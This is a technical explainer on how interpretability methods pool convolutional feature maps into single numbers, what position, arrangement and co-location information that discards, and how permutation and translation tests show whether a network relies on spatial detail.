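# Spatial pooling of convolutional feature maps in interpretability: what it loses and how to keep spatial detail

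## Filters, feature maps and the one-number summary

A convolutional neural network, common in image recognition, applies small learned detectors called *filters* at every place in its input. For each image, a filter produces a grid of numbers giving the strength of its response at each place. Interpretability research, the attempt to explain what a trained network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs, often starts from these grids. Researchers then commonly replace each grid with a single number, such as its average or largest value, and use only that number when they name the filter, write rules about it or train a detector for a human concept. This replacement, called *spatial pooling*, makes explanations much easier to build but deletes the record of where in the image the filter responded. How much that matters depends on the layer, the question and especially whether the network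 performs the same pooling itself.

### What a convolutional layer produces

A filter is a small block of weights. Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, gives the usual definition: the block is a few cells wide and high, often 3 by 3, and as deep as the layer's input has channels (three for a colour image). The layer places the block over one spot of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products and a constant. It then passes the sum through an activation function, typically the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max{0, x}, which turns negative sums into zero. The block moves on by a fixed step, the *stride*, and the layer repeats the calculation. For filter $c$ with weights $F_c$ and constant $b_c$, input $X$ and a stride of 1, the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ is

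$$A_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_{u,v}\sum_{d} F_c(u,v,d)\; X(i+u,\; j+v,\; d)\Big).$$

The weights do not depend on $i$ or $j$, so the filter is the same detector at every position. It therefore makes sense to compare its activation in one corner with that in another.

A layer with $C$ filters therefore turns one image into an array of $C$ by $H$ by $W$ numbers. The $H$ by $W$ grid for a single filter is that filter's *feature map*. Each row and column of the grid defines a *position*, and the $C$ activations there, one from each filter, form the *position vector*. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes this vector as a depth-wise slice of the activations. All filters of a layer share one grid, so row 2, column 3 refers to the same part of the image in every feature map. Two filters are *co-located* when they are active at the same position,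 which only the unpooled array records.

Terminology varies between papers. A filter may be called a kernel, channel, unit or neuron, and a feature map may be called an activation map or, confusingly, also a channel. Some papers put the filter axis last and write $H$ by $W$ by $C$, but the order makes no real difference.

### What one position depends on

It is tempting to lay the grid over the image and read each position as a report on the square beneath it. The region that can affect a position is in fact larger than that square. This region is the position's *receptive field*, and pixels outside it have no influence on the activation at all. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network whose layers $l = 1, \dots, L$ have filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$:

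$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i\Big).$$

Two layers of 3 by 3 filters with stride 1 have a receptive field of width $r = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5$, so each position depends on 25 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2, $r$ becomes $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$. Neighbouring positions are then 2 pixels apart, so their receptive fields overlap heavily.

The mismatch is much larger in deep networks. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier common in this literature, Araujo and colleagues compute a receptive field 483 pixels wide at a stride of 32. An image 224 pixels wide produces a final grid of 7 by 7 positions, so the receptive field is about fifteen times as wide as a grid square. It is also more than twice as wide as the image, so even a corner position can depend on every pixel.

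The pixels in a receptive field do not all influence the activation equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured influence by the partial derivative of an activation with respect to each input pixel. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field reach the activation along many paths through the layers, while those at the edge have very few, so influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian. With $n$ stacked layers, the width of this *effective* receptive field grows like $\sqrt{n}$ and the theoretical width grows like $n$, so the effective field occupies a shrinking fraction of the theoretical one. The proof covers simplified networks (linear ones, or ones with random weights and some independence assumptions). They also observed that the effective field grows during training. For trained networks, it is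 safer to conclude only that a position mostly reflects the image around its centre, with influence fading gradually and some dependence on distant context.

### Five ways to reduce a map to one number

Write $m(i,j)$ for the values of one feature map. The *pooled summaries* that matter here are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} m(i,j), \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_{i,j}\, m(i,j),$$

$$L_1 = \sum_{i,j} \lvert m(i,j)\rvert, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} m(i,j)^2},$$

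$$\text{top-}N\text{ mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)\in T_N} m(i,j),$$

where $T_N$ is the set of the $N$ positions with the largest values. Taking the mean of every map in a layer is *global average pooling*, or GAP.

Some of these summaries are special cases or rescaled versions of others. The top-$N$ mean is the maximum when $N = 1$ and the mean when $N = HW$ (Alameda-Pineda, Pilzer and colleagues, 2017, *Viraliency*). After a ReLU no value is negative, so the $L_1$ norm is the mean multiplied by the number of positions, and for a fixed grid size both rank any set of images in the same order. For most convolutional layers, then, a paper that reports $L_1$ norms and one that reports means are using the same summary at different scales. The $L_2$ norm is different because squaring gives a few high values more weight than many low ones with the same sum.

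### Pooling in the network and pooling by the analyst

The same formula can play two quite different roles, and papers do not always make clear which one is in play.

*Pooling in the network* is part of the model's own computation. ResNet-50 is again the standard case. *Inference of Recyclable Objects with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) lists its final layers: an output of 7 by 7 by 2,048, then global average pooling down to 2,048 numbers, then a dense layer with 1,000 outputs, one per class. The last two steps form the *head*, the part of a classifier that turns the last feature maps into class scores (*logits*). With weights $w_{kc}$ and constants $b_k$, the score of class $k$ is

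$$z_k = b_k + \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_{kc}\;\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_c(i,j).$$

The head receives only the mean of each map, so an analyst who averages this layer repeats a step the model already performs.

Other heads pool differently. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues built a network that predicts how widely an image will spread on social media, and they let training choose a separate $N$ for each filter's top-$N$ mean. Many architectures also contain layers that pool small patches instead of the whole map. Thoma's example, a 2 by 2 maximum with a stride of 2, keeps a quarter of the values and still outputs a grid.

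*Pooling by the analyst* is done afterwards, outside the model, only to simplify an explanation. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), which scores textual descriptions of neurons, defines an aggregation function that reduces a neuron's feature map to one number, and uses the average. *Summit* (2019), a visualisation system, takes each channel's maximum for every image and describes this as equivalent to global max-pooling at each layer. The arithmetic is the same, but the network does not compute those maxima at its intermediate layers. It passes the whole maps on to the next layer, whose filters combine neighbouring position vectors.

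Both roles can occur within one method. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and an image generator to find descriptions for neurons. It pools a layer's output if that output is still a grid, and leaves it unchanged if it is already one-dimensional, as it is after the network's own average pooling. Its main comparisons on ResNets use a layer whose output is already one-dimensional, so the model does the pooling. If the same code were run one block earlier in the network, *LINE* would do the pooling itself. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) combines the two kinds of pooling. Where a pooling layer follows a convolution, it takes the maps from the pooling layer's output and then reduces each map to its $L_1$ norm. To tell which kind of pooling a paper relies on, a reader has to find which layer the numbers come from and which operation the network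 applies next.

### Why analysts pool

Size is the most obvious reason for pooling. The last feature maps of ResNet-50 hold 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 values per image, while their means hold only 2,048. Earlier layers can be larger. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) gives a range of 25,088 to 802,816 values for the ReLU layers sampled from a ResNet-50. It used an alternative to pooling, projecting the activations onto 8,000 random directions. Zaigrajew and colleagues begin by running 50,000 images through the network. At four bytes per value, storing the full last-layer maps for that many images would take about 20 gigabytes, compared with 0.4 for the pooled values and 160 for the largest of those ReLU layers.

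Keeping every position also enlarges any model the analyst then trains on the activations. A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activation space, which the analyst finds by training a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from other images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes flattening a convolutional layer into one long vector as input to this classifier. The classifier then needs one weight for every filter at every position, or 100,352 weights in the example above, and it often has few images to learn from. Nicolson and colleagues used 70 per concept in their experiments on skin lesions. According to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), later methods used average pooling to reduce the memory that flattening requires. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) combines spatial averaging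 with principal component analysis, which compresses data into fewer dimensions, for much the same reason.

A second reason, which would apply even with unlimited memory, is that objects appear in different places in different images, and this affects comparisons between unpooled maps. Suppose a filter produces a single 8 in the top left corner for one photograph and a single 8 in the bottom right for another. The Euclidean distance between the two unpooled maps is $\sqrt{64 + 64} \approx 11.3$, while the distance from either map to a blank one is 8. An algorithm that groups images by distance would therefore treat moving the object as a larger change than removing it. All five summaries give the two photographs the same value.

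Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, cluster images by the activations of a whole layer. They pool over location because they consider it a confounding factor, since an animal is still an animal wherever it appears in the picture. When they kept the spatial information, the clustering found fewer groups, most of which also appeared with pooling. This supports pooling as a way to get more clusters, but it is weaker evidence about whether the network uses position, because a clustering algorithm can fail on unpooled maps even if later layers make good use of the positions in them.

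Finally, one number per filter is convenient for naming filters and reasoning with them. Many naming methods rank images by how strongly a filter responds and look at the top few, which requires a single value per image. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree for CNN* (2022), for instance, illustrates each concept with the five images that have the highest average for it. Kopf and colleagues also need single values, because one of their scores is the share of image pairs in which the image generated from a description activates the neuron more than an ordinary image does.

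Rules go one step further and turn the number into true or false. Townsend and colleagues count a filter as active when its norm exceeds that filter's average over the training images, and they write logical rules over the results. Such a rule set is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that the analyst fits to imitate the network. The measure of its success as an imitation is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the surrogate $g$ and the network $f$ give the same output:

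$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,\big].$$

Accuracy, by contrast, compares a model's outputs with the correct labels, so fidelity can't be calculated from the two models' accuracies. On one task with three kinds of road scene, Townsend and colleagues report test accuracies of 90.2% for the network and 81.6% for the rules. With those accuracies, fidelity could be anywhere from 71.8%, if the two models never err on the same image, to 91.4%, if the rules repeat all of the network's wrong answers and also err on some other images.

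### A running example

For example, a filter might produce a 4 by 4 feature map for each of three images. In image 1, the filter responds strongly at a single position, the top left corner. In image 2, it responds weakly over the whole left half. In image 3, it responds strongly in two opposite corners.

$$
m_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 8&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}\quad
m_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}\quad
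m_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 8&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&8 \end{pmatrix}
$$

For image 3, the values sum to 16 over 16 positions, so the mean is 1.0. The $L_2$ norm is $\sqrt{64 + 64} \approx 11.31$. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Image | Mean | Maximum | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one cell of 8, top left | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2: eight cells of 1, left half | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 2.83 |
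| 3: two cells of 8, opposite corners | 1.0 | 8 | 16 | 11.31 |

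## What averaging and taking the maximum discard

Images 1 and 2 in the running example have the same mean, and images 1 and 3 have the same maximum. The table below lists six properties that pooling can remove and, for each one, compares two 4 by 4 cases that differ in that property.

| Property | The two cases | Means | Maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | One 8 in the top left corner, or in the bottom right | 0.5 and 0.5 | 8 and 8 |
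| Arrangement | Two 8s side by side, or in opposite corners | 1.0 and 1.0 | 8 and 8 |
| Number of detections | One 8 (image 1), or two (image 3) | 0.5 and 1.0 | 8 and 8 |
| Extent | One cell of 1, or eight (image 2) | 0.0625 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Peak height, for the same total | One 8 (image 1), or eight 1s (image 2) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 8 and 1 |
| Co-location | Two filters, each with one 8, at the same position or at different ones | 0.5 per filter in both | 8 per filter in both |

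### Position and arrangement

All five summaries depend on the values in a map, not on their positions, so shuffling the cells changes none of them. Sixteen 4 by 4 maps have a single 8 and zeros elsewhere, and all sixteen have the same summaries. The same is true of the 120 maps with two 8s and zeros elsewhere, and of the 12,870 with eight 1s and eight 0s, which include image 2 and a checkerboard.

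Losing the spatial arrangement also makes it hard to tell several objects from one large one. Two activations of 8 side by side might come from one wide object, while two in opposite corners more likely come from two objects.

Pooling over small patches has the same effect, but milder. Kelleher and Dobnik (2018), in *What is not where*, explain that after such a layer the network records that a feature occurred in a region, but not where within it. Each further pooling layer discards more detail about position. Global pooling treats the whole image as one region, although the full set of pooled values can still carry some information about position if some filters respond only in certain parts of the image.

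### What the mean leaves out

The mean of a non-negative map is the fraction of positions that are active times their average activation. In image 1, one of 16 positions is active, with a value of 8, so the mean is 1/16 × 8 = 0.5. In image 2, eight of 16 positions are active, with an average value of 1, so the mean is 8/16 × 1 = 0.5. A strong response at one position can therefore have the same mean as a weak response over half the image.

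The general version takes a little linear algebra. Write a 7 by 7 map as a list $m$ of 49 numbers with mean $\bar m$, and split it into a constant part and a remainder:

$$m = \bar m\,\mathbf{1} + d, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{49} d_i = 0.$$

Averaging keeps $\bar m$, which has one dimension, and discards $d$, which has 48. The changes that sum to zero leave the mean unaffected and form the *null space* of averaging. For example, turning image 2's map into image 1's adds 7 to the top left cell and subtracts 1 from each of the other seven active cells. A ReLU rules out changes that would make any value negative, but many maps still share the same mean.

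Localised responses lose the most. If $k$ of a map's $n$ cells are active at the same height $h$, the constant part accounts for this share of the map's sum of squares:

$$\frac{n\,\bar m^2}{\sum_i m_i^2} = \frac{n\,(kh/n)^2}{k h^2} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

The share is a half for image 2 and only a sixteenth for image 1.

Counting dimensions can exaggerate the loss, though, because neighbouring values in real maps are often similar. A Fourier transform rewrites a map as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The mean is the zero-frequency term, up to a constant, and the other terms contain all the variation across the map. *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rippel, Snoek and Adams, 2015) proposes pooling by cropping the high frequencies, because inputs with spatial structure, such as natural images, have most of their power in the low ones. Global averaging is the extreme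 case. It removes every frequency except zero, so it loses little from a nearly flat map but a great deal from one with a single peak.

The same caution applies to *Wise-SrNet* (Rahimzadeh, Safi and colleagues, 2021), which argues that averaging 256 values (a 16 by 16 map) removes much more information than averaging 49. Averaging the larger map does remove more dimensions, 255 against 48, but neighbouring values on a finer grid may also be more redundant. The paper replaces GAP with learned weights for each position and filter, and reports top-1 accuracy gains of 2% to 8% on images 224 pixels wide. Those gains come from training a different network, so they don't measure what an analyst loses by averaging the maps of an existing one.

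The $L_1$ norm of a non-negative map is a rescaled mean, so it has the same null space. Interpretability methods usually sum the raw activations, and this sum cannot distinguish images 1 and 2, which both sum to 8. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) ranks the sum above the mean and the maximum for pooling a collection of feature vectors. It proves that a sum can preserve the whole collection, a mean only the proportions of its elements, and a maximum only which distinct elements occur. The proofs first pass every element through a suitably chosen function, so the result for sums does not carry over to raw activations.

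When a map has negative values, averaging can also cancel them against positive ones. A map with a 4 in one corner, a −4 in another and zeros elsewhere has a mean of 0, the same as a blank map. Its $L_1$ norm is 8, so the $L_1$ norm is no longer a rescaled mean when values are signed. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) warns of this cancellation for tanh, an activation function with outputs between −1 and 1. An analyst who reads a layer before its ReLU faces the same risk.

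### What the maximum leaves out

*Alpha-Integration Pooling for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes max-pooling as giving a weight of 1 to the largest value and 0 to all the others. In image 1, each of the other 15 cells could take any value up to 8 without changing the maximum. Image 3, for example, has a second detection as strong as the first, and its maximum is still 8.

The maximum also depends on one cell, which may be noise. Raising one cell of a 4 by 4 map by $\delta$ raises the mean by $\delta/16$ but can raise the maximum by as much as $\delta$. A single spurious 8 on a blank map therefore gives the same maximum as a real detection of 8. The maximum never amplifies a disturbance, though, so *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019) slightly overstates the problem when it says that small disturbances to a feature map lead to big changes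 after max-pooling.

Larger maps offer more chances for such accidents. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, model a feature that is either on or off at each of $P$ positions, and on with probability $\alpha$. The expected mean is $\alpha$ for any $P$, while the expected maximum is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^P.$$

If a filter fires by accident at 1% of positions, and positions are independent, it fires by accident at least once in 39% of 7 by 7 maps and 86% of 14 by 14 maps. Boureau and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false because nearby features are strongly correlated, so the rate probably rises less steeply with map size in real maps.

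The same formula shows when the maximum works well. Suppose a feature is on at 1% of positions in one class of images and 0.01% in another. On a 14 by 14 grid, the maximum is 1 for 86% of images in the first class and 2% in the second. The average also differs between the classes, at about 0.01 and 0.0001, but it varies so much from image to image that it separates them less cleanly. Boureau and colleagues conclude that the maximum is particularly suited to rare features.

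### Two summaries, two rankings

In the running example, the mean ranks image 3 first and ties images 1 and 2, while the maximum ties images 1 and 3 and ranks image 2 last. If the eight active cells of image 2 rise from 1 to 1.5, image 2 ranks above image 1 by the mean (0.75 against 0.5) but still below it by the maximum (1.5 against 8). The choice of summary can therefore change which images count as a filter's strongest examples.

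Which ranking is more useful depends on what the analyst is looking for. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a classifier for crop diseases, computes both the average and the maximum of each of its final 14 by 14 maps and passes both to its last layers. The average is meant to suit diffuse conditions such as nutrient deficiency, and the maximum localised ones such as scab. Keeping both also distinguishes all three images in the running example, whose average and maximum pairs are (0.5, 8), (0.5, 1) and (1.0, 8), but it still discards the position and arrangement of the activations.

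### Which filters were active together

So far the losses have concerned one filter at a time, but the loss of co-location involves at least two.

Take one filter that responds to red and another that responds to stripes. Image A contains a red striped triangle, and image B contains a plain red square and a striped circle of another colour. Suppose each filter produces a single 8 in each image. The position vectors, written as (red, striped), are then:

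- **Image A:** (8, 8) at the triangle and (0, 0) everywhere else.
- **Image B:** (8, 0) at the square, (0, 8) at the circle and (0, 0) everywhere else.

On a 4 by 4 grid, mean pooling gives (0.5, 0.5) and max pooling gives (8, 8) for both images. A rule such as "red and striped" would be true of both, although nothing in image B is both red and striped.

Other filters may help here, since a filter for triangles would respond only to image A. They help less when two objects swap properties. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a red apple with a green pear, and a green apple with a red pear. Both scenes contain red, green, an apple and a pear, so separate detectors for colour and shape give the same set of responses. A filter for the combination "red apple" would tell the scenes apart, but the network must have learned one.

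Multiplying activations before pooling would preserve whether features occur at the same position. The product of the red and striped activations, summed over positions, is 64 for image A and 0 for image B. *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) applies this idea to every pair of features from two networks, then pools the products, so the result shows which features coincide but not where. However, 2,048 filters give about 2.1 million distinct products, many more than the 100,352 values in the unpooled maps.

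Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) tested how much this loss matters in practice in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. They used SigLIP, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each, much like a grid of position vectors. They froze the network and trained small classifiers to name the colour and shape of one target object among 10 to 50 others. They then made pairs of images in which the target swapped its colour or shape with another object, so the overall counts of colours and shapes stayed the same.

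Classifiers given one vector for the whole image, either the average of the patches or SigLIP's own summary, scored at most 3.5% on these pairs, where chance is 2.8%. A classifier that learned to weight the patches before combining them scored 93.5%, and one given the target's location scored 99.3%, so the information was present in the patches. The single-vector classifiers were nearly perfect when the target appeared alone, so the clutter caused their failure.

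These synthetic scenes are a severe test because they are designed so that counting features does not help. On photographs, where the task was to answer two questions about objects of the same kind but different colours, the single vectors reached about 4% and the weighted patches 17%. Even with the target's location, accuracy was only 33%, so pooling was not the only obstacle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports a similar result for another transformer, DINOv2, on synthetic scenes, where a probe that weighted all the patch vectors recovered 92.2% of the information about which features belonged together. Both studies concern transformers, whose patches exchange information across the whole image, so the percentages may not apply to convolutional networks.

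### Small objects and the size of the map

Clutter is a particular problem for small objects because the mean dilutes a local response. Suppose a change to one object affects $M$ of a map's $N$ positions, by $\bar\Delta$ on average. As Michalkiewicz and colleagues derive, the pooled value then changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\bar\Delta.$$

When a 7 by 7 map is averaged, an object that activates one position contributes 1/49 (about 2%) of its local response to the average. Its contribution to squared distances shrinks by the square of that fraction, to about 0.04%. Weak or competing responses at other positions can easily outweigh the object's contribution. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) describes the same dilution in the class scores of networks that average their last layer.

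The fraction $M/N$ depends partly on the layer. In a ResNet-50 with a 224-pixel input, an early block has a 56 by 56 grid and the last block has a 7 by 7 grid. An object 8 pixels wide covers about 4 of the 3,136 early positions, or 0.13%. In the last layer the object is smaller than a grid square, but a filter that responds to it activates at least one of the 49 positions, or about 2%. A 32-pixel object covers about 2% of either grid. The number of active positions can differ from the number of grid squares an object covers, because large receptive fields can spread a response over more positions and an edge filter responds to only part of the object.

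Input resolution also matters, and its effect depends on whether the larger image shows a wider scene or the same scene enlarged. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) gives ResNet-50's final grid as 2 by 2 for a 64-pixel input and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one. If a 448-pixel image shows a wider scene than a 224-pixel image at the same scale, an object that activated one position in 49 activates one in 196. Enlarging the original photograph instead leaves the object's share of the grid unchanged, but the receptive field stays the same number of pixels wide, so the filter covers less of the object and may respond differently.

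A wider scene may also contain more objects. *Global Sum Pooling* (Aich and Stavness, 2018) considers an image $m$ times as wide and high with $m^2$ times as many objects. The mean stays the same while the sum grows with the count, so the paper uses the sum in networks that count cars, people and wheat spikes. The mean and the $L_1$ norm can therefore rank images differently when image sizes vary.

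A threshold for calling a filter "active" may also mean something quite different when the image resolution changes. When Touvron and colleagues fed 64-pixel images to a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, the share of pooled values that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%.

The best pooling for small objects may depend on the data. In *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) trained networks with four kinds of global pooling to find a digit 3 among other digits, where the 3 filled between 0.075% and 19.1% of the canvas. The choice of pooling made little difference when the 3 was larger, and the maximum did best when it was small. On tissue images, though, the mean and a learned weighting did best when the lesions were smallest. Pawlowski and colleagues caution that this result may reflect their small dataset.

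### When the discarded detail is a nuisance

Boureau and colleagues describe pooling as an attempt to keep the information that matters for a task and discard the rest, and say the difficulty is deciding which is which. If the task is to tell whether an image contains an eye, the eye's location is *nuisance variation*, a difference between images that doesn't affect the answer. Kelleher and Dobnik trace this argument to Yann LeCun, who accepted some loss of position in his 1989 work on digit recognition because a feature's precise location was not relevant to the class.

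Removing irrelevant variation, such as a concept's position, makes learning easier. Suppose an analyst has 70 example images of a concept that occupies one of 49 positions in each. A classifier trained on the flattened maps sees, on average, fewer than two examples of the concept at each position. After averaging, all 70 examples help fit the same weights. Averaging also reduces noise. If the noise is independent across the 49 positions, its standard deviation in the mean is a seventh of that at one position, but the reduction is smaller when noise at neighbouring positions is correlated.

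The argument for pooling is strongest when an analyst wants to know whether a pattern is present and uses a summary suited to the pattern's size. It is weaker as a justification for everything pooling discards, which includes the arrangement of features as well as an object's position. Moving an object around a 7 by 7 grid gives at most 49 placements, but the mean and the maximum are unchanged by all 49! (about $6 \times 10^{62}$) ways of reordering the cells, even if each filter's map is reordered differently. A face moved to another corner of a photograph is still a face, but it would not be one if its eyes, nose and mouth were scattered across the image.

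## Testing whether the network itself uses position

When the parts of a face are scattered across an image, a person no longer sees a face, but a particular network might still give the image the same class. If the layers after a filter do not use the position of its responses, an explanation of the network's output can leave position out. An analyst should therefore check whether those layers use position before choosing how to summarize the filter's feature map. The analyst can sometimes tell from the architecture, and otherwise has to experiment on the network.

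### What comes after the layer

The easiest case is a last convolutional layer followed by GAP and a linear head, as in ResNet-50. The head receives only the means, so rearranging a map's cells cannot change any score. Because the head is linear, applying it at each position and averaging the scores would give the same result. In the running example, images 1 and 2 each contribute 0.5 times the filter's weight, and image 3 contributes twice as much. The maximum is a poor summary here because it differs between images 1 and 2, which affect the scores equally, and is the same for images 1 and 3, which affect them differently.

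Some older architectures instead flatten the last maps into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every filter at every position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trace this design from LeNet through AlexNet to VGG. Write $\bar w_c$ for the average of filter $c$'s weights in one unit of that layer, and $\bar A_c$ for the mean of its map. The unit's input is then

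$$b + \sum_c\sum_{i,j} w_c(i,j)A_c(i,j) = b + HW\sum_c \bar w_c\bar A_c + \sum_c\sum_{i,j}\big(w_c(i,j)-\bar w_c\big)\big(A_c(i,j)-\bar A_c\big).$$

Mean pooling discards only the last term. Suppose a filter's weight is 1 in the top left corner, −1 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Image 1 contributes 8, and the same peak moved to the bottom right contributes −8, although the mean is 0.5 both times. But the last term is small if training has made the weights nearly equal across positions, so the architecture alone doesn't show that position matters. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that a CAV trained on flattened maps can also weight positions differently.

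At an intermediate layer, the next operation is usually another convolution, whose output depends on how nearby activations are arranged. Suppose the next filter adds two horizontally adjacent cells, subtracts 10 and applies a ReLU. Two 8s side by side produce an activation of 6, while two 8s in opposite corners produce 0 everywhere. The two maps have the same pooled summaries, so the summaries can't be used to predict whether the next filter responds.

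### Permuting positions

The most direct test rearranges the activations and measures what happens to the output:

1. Run an image through the network as far as the chosen layer, and store the activations.
2. Rearrange the positions at random and run the remaining layers on the result.
3. Record the change in each class score and whether the top class changed.
4. Repeat with several permutations and many images, and keep the results for each class separate.

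The analyst can apply one permutation $\pi$ to all filters or draw a separate permutation $\pi_c$ for each:

$$\text{shared: } A'_c(p) = A_c(\pi(p)), \qquad \text{separate: } A'_c(p) = A_c(\pi_c(p)).$$

A permutation shared by all channels moves whole position vectors, so it destroys arrangement but preserves co-location, while a separate permutation for each channel destroys both. In the earlier example of the red striped triangle, a shared permutation keeps the red and striped activations together. On a 4 by 4 grid, separate permutations split them 15 times out of 16, which makes the feature map look like that of the image with a red square and a striped circle.

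| What follows the layer | Shared permutation | Separate permutations |
|---|---|---|
| GAP and a linear head | No change | No change |
| 1 by 1 convolutions with ReLUs, then GAP | No change | Scores can change |
| 3 by 3 convolutions | Scores can change | Scores can change |
| Flattening and a fully connected head | Scores can change | Scores can change |

The first row is a check on the code, because any change larger than rounding error indicates a bug. If only separate permutations change the scores, an explanation needs to record which filters were active together but not where they were active.

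Large changes are harder to interpret. *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2020) applied separate permutations to VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-pixel images in 100 classes. Shuffling the inputs to the last 30% of the convolutional layers at test time cut accuracy from 74.10% to 23.49%. A new network trained with the same shuffling reached 74.07%. The task evidently doesn't require spatial arrangement in those layers, even though the ordinary network lost most of its accuracy without it.

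Permuting activations at test time may change an ordinary network's output substantially because the network learned to use their arrangement, or because permuted activations are unlike anything the later layers received in training, so those layers respond to them arbitrarily. A test-time permutation cannot separate these explanations, and retraining produces a different network. A small change after permutation is therefore good evidence that position matters little to the output, but a large change is weaker evidence that the network relies on position for ordinary images.

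Shuffling can lower a classifier's score even when the classifier is trained on shuffled data. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) fed altered activations to linear classifiers and measured mean average precision, a score for ranking images by class. At the third convolutional layer, shuffling positions with a new permutation for each image, shared across its maps, lowered the score from 50.7 to 41.0. Keeping only each map's maximum raised it from 50.7 to 54.1. A shuffled map still contains its maximum, so missing information cannot explain why shuffling did worse than taking the maximum. Unpredictable placement probably made the features harder for a linear classifier to use.

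Scrambling only neighbouring positions is a useful control for scrambling the whole feature map. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained networks with small receptive fields, froze them and trained further convolutional layers on top. They then applied a shared permutation between the two parts. Scrambling the whole grid reduced accuracy much more than local scrambling did, which suggests that the loss came from disrupting the overall layout and not just from scrambling itself. The effect was strongest for sketches, weaker for ImageNet photographs and weakest for a collection of animal photographs.

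They also found large differences between classes. With a receptive field of 11 pixels in the frozen part, some ImageNet classes kept 91% of their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) after scrambling, while others kept only 5%. Classes with distinctive textures, such as zebra and brain coral, were among the least affected, while water tower and horse cart were among the most. An average over all classes could therefore make pooling seem justified for horse cart, even though only the results for classes like zebra support it.

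Whether the network uses position also depends on which output is being explained. When Fan and colleagues trained an object detector with shuffling in the last layer of its main network, its mean average precision fell from 50% to 34%. The share of predictions with the right class stayed at about 73%, but localisation errors doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%. Pooling that layer might therefore be acceptable when explaining the class the detector predicted, but not when explaining where it drew the box.

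Results from small images may not carry over to larger ones. On CIFAR-100, training with shuffling in the last 54% of VGG-16's layers lowered accuracy by only 2.66 percentage points. On ImageNet, shuffling just the last 6% of ResNet-50's layers lowered it by 0.79 points.

### Moving an object across the frame

A translation test moves the object in the input instead of scrambling the activations, so it tests the whole network rather than only the later layers. The analyst pastes the object at many places on a fixed background, or takes shifted crops of a photograph, and plots the class score against location. However, a plain background may be unlike the network's training images, and a shifted crop brings in new content at one edge.

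*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a simple version of this test. A small network learns to distinguish plus signs from circles near the centre of a 16 by 16 image and is then tested on the same shapes near the corners. A convolutional network with global max-pooling loses no accuracy at the new locations.

Global pooling does not guarantee such stability in larger networks. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a ResNet-50, which averages its last feature maps, on 200 ImageNet classes and compared its predictions for pairs of diagonal shifts between 1 and 64 pixels. The predictions agreed for only 90.21% of pairs.

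Strides are one cause of this sensitivity to position. ResNet-50 has a total stride of 32, so shifting an image by 32 pixels moves its final feature maps by roughly one cell. A shift of 16 pixels makes the layers sample the image at different points, which can change the values in the maps. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that adding GAP to VGG-based networks made them much less sensitive to translation but left a periodic pattern of sensitivity, which it attributes to the fixed windows of the pooling layers. Testing only shifts that are multiples of the stride could miss this effect, so the plot should include the shifts in between.

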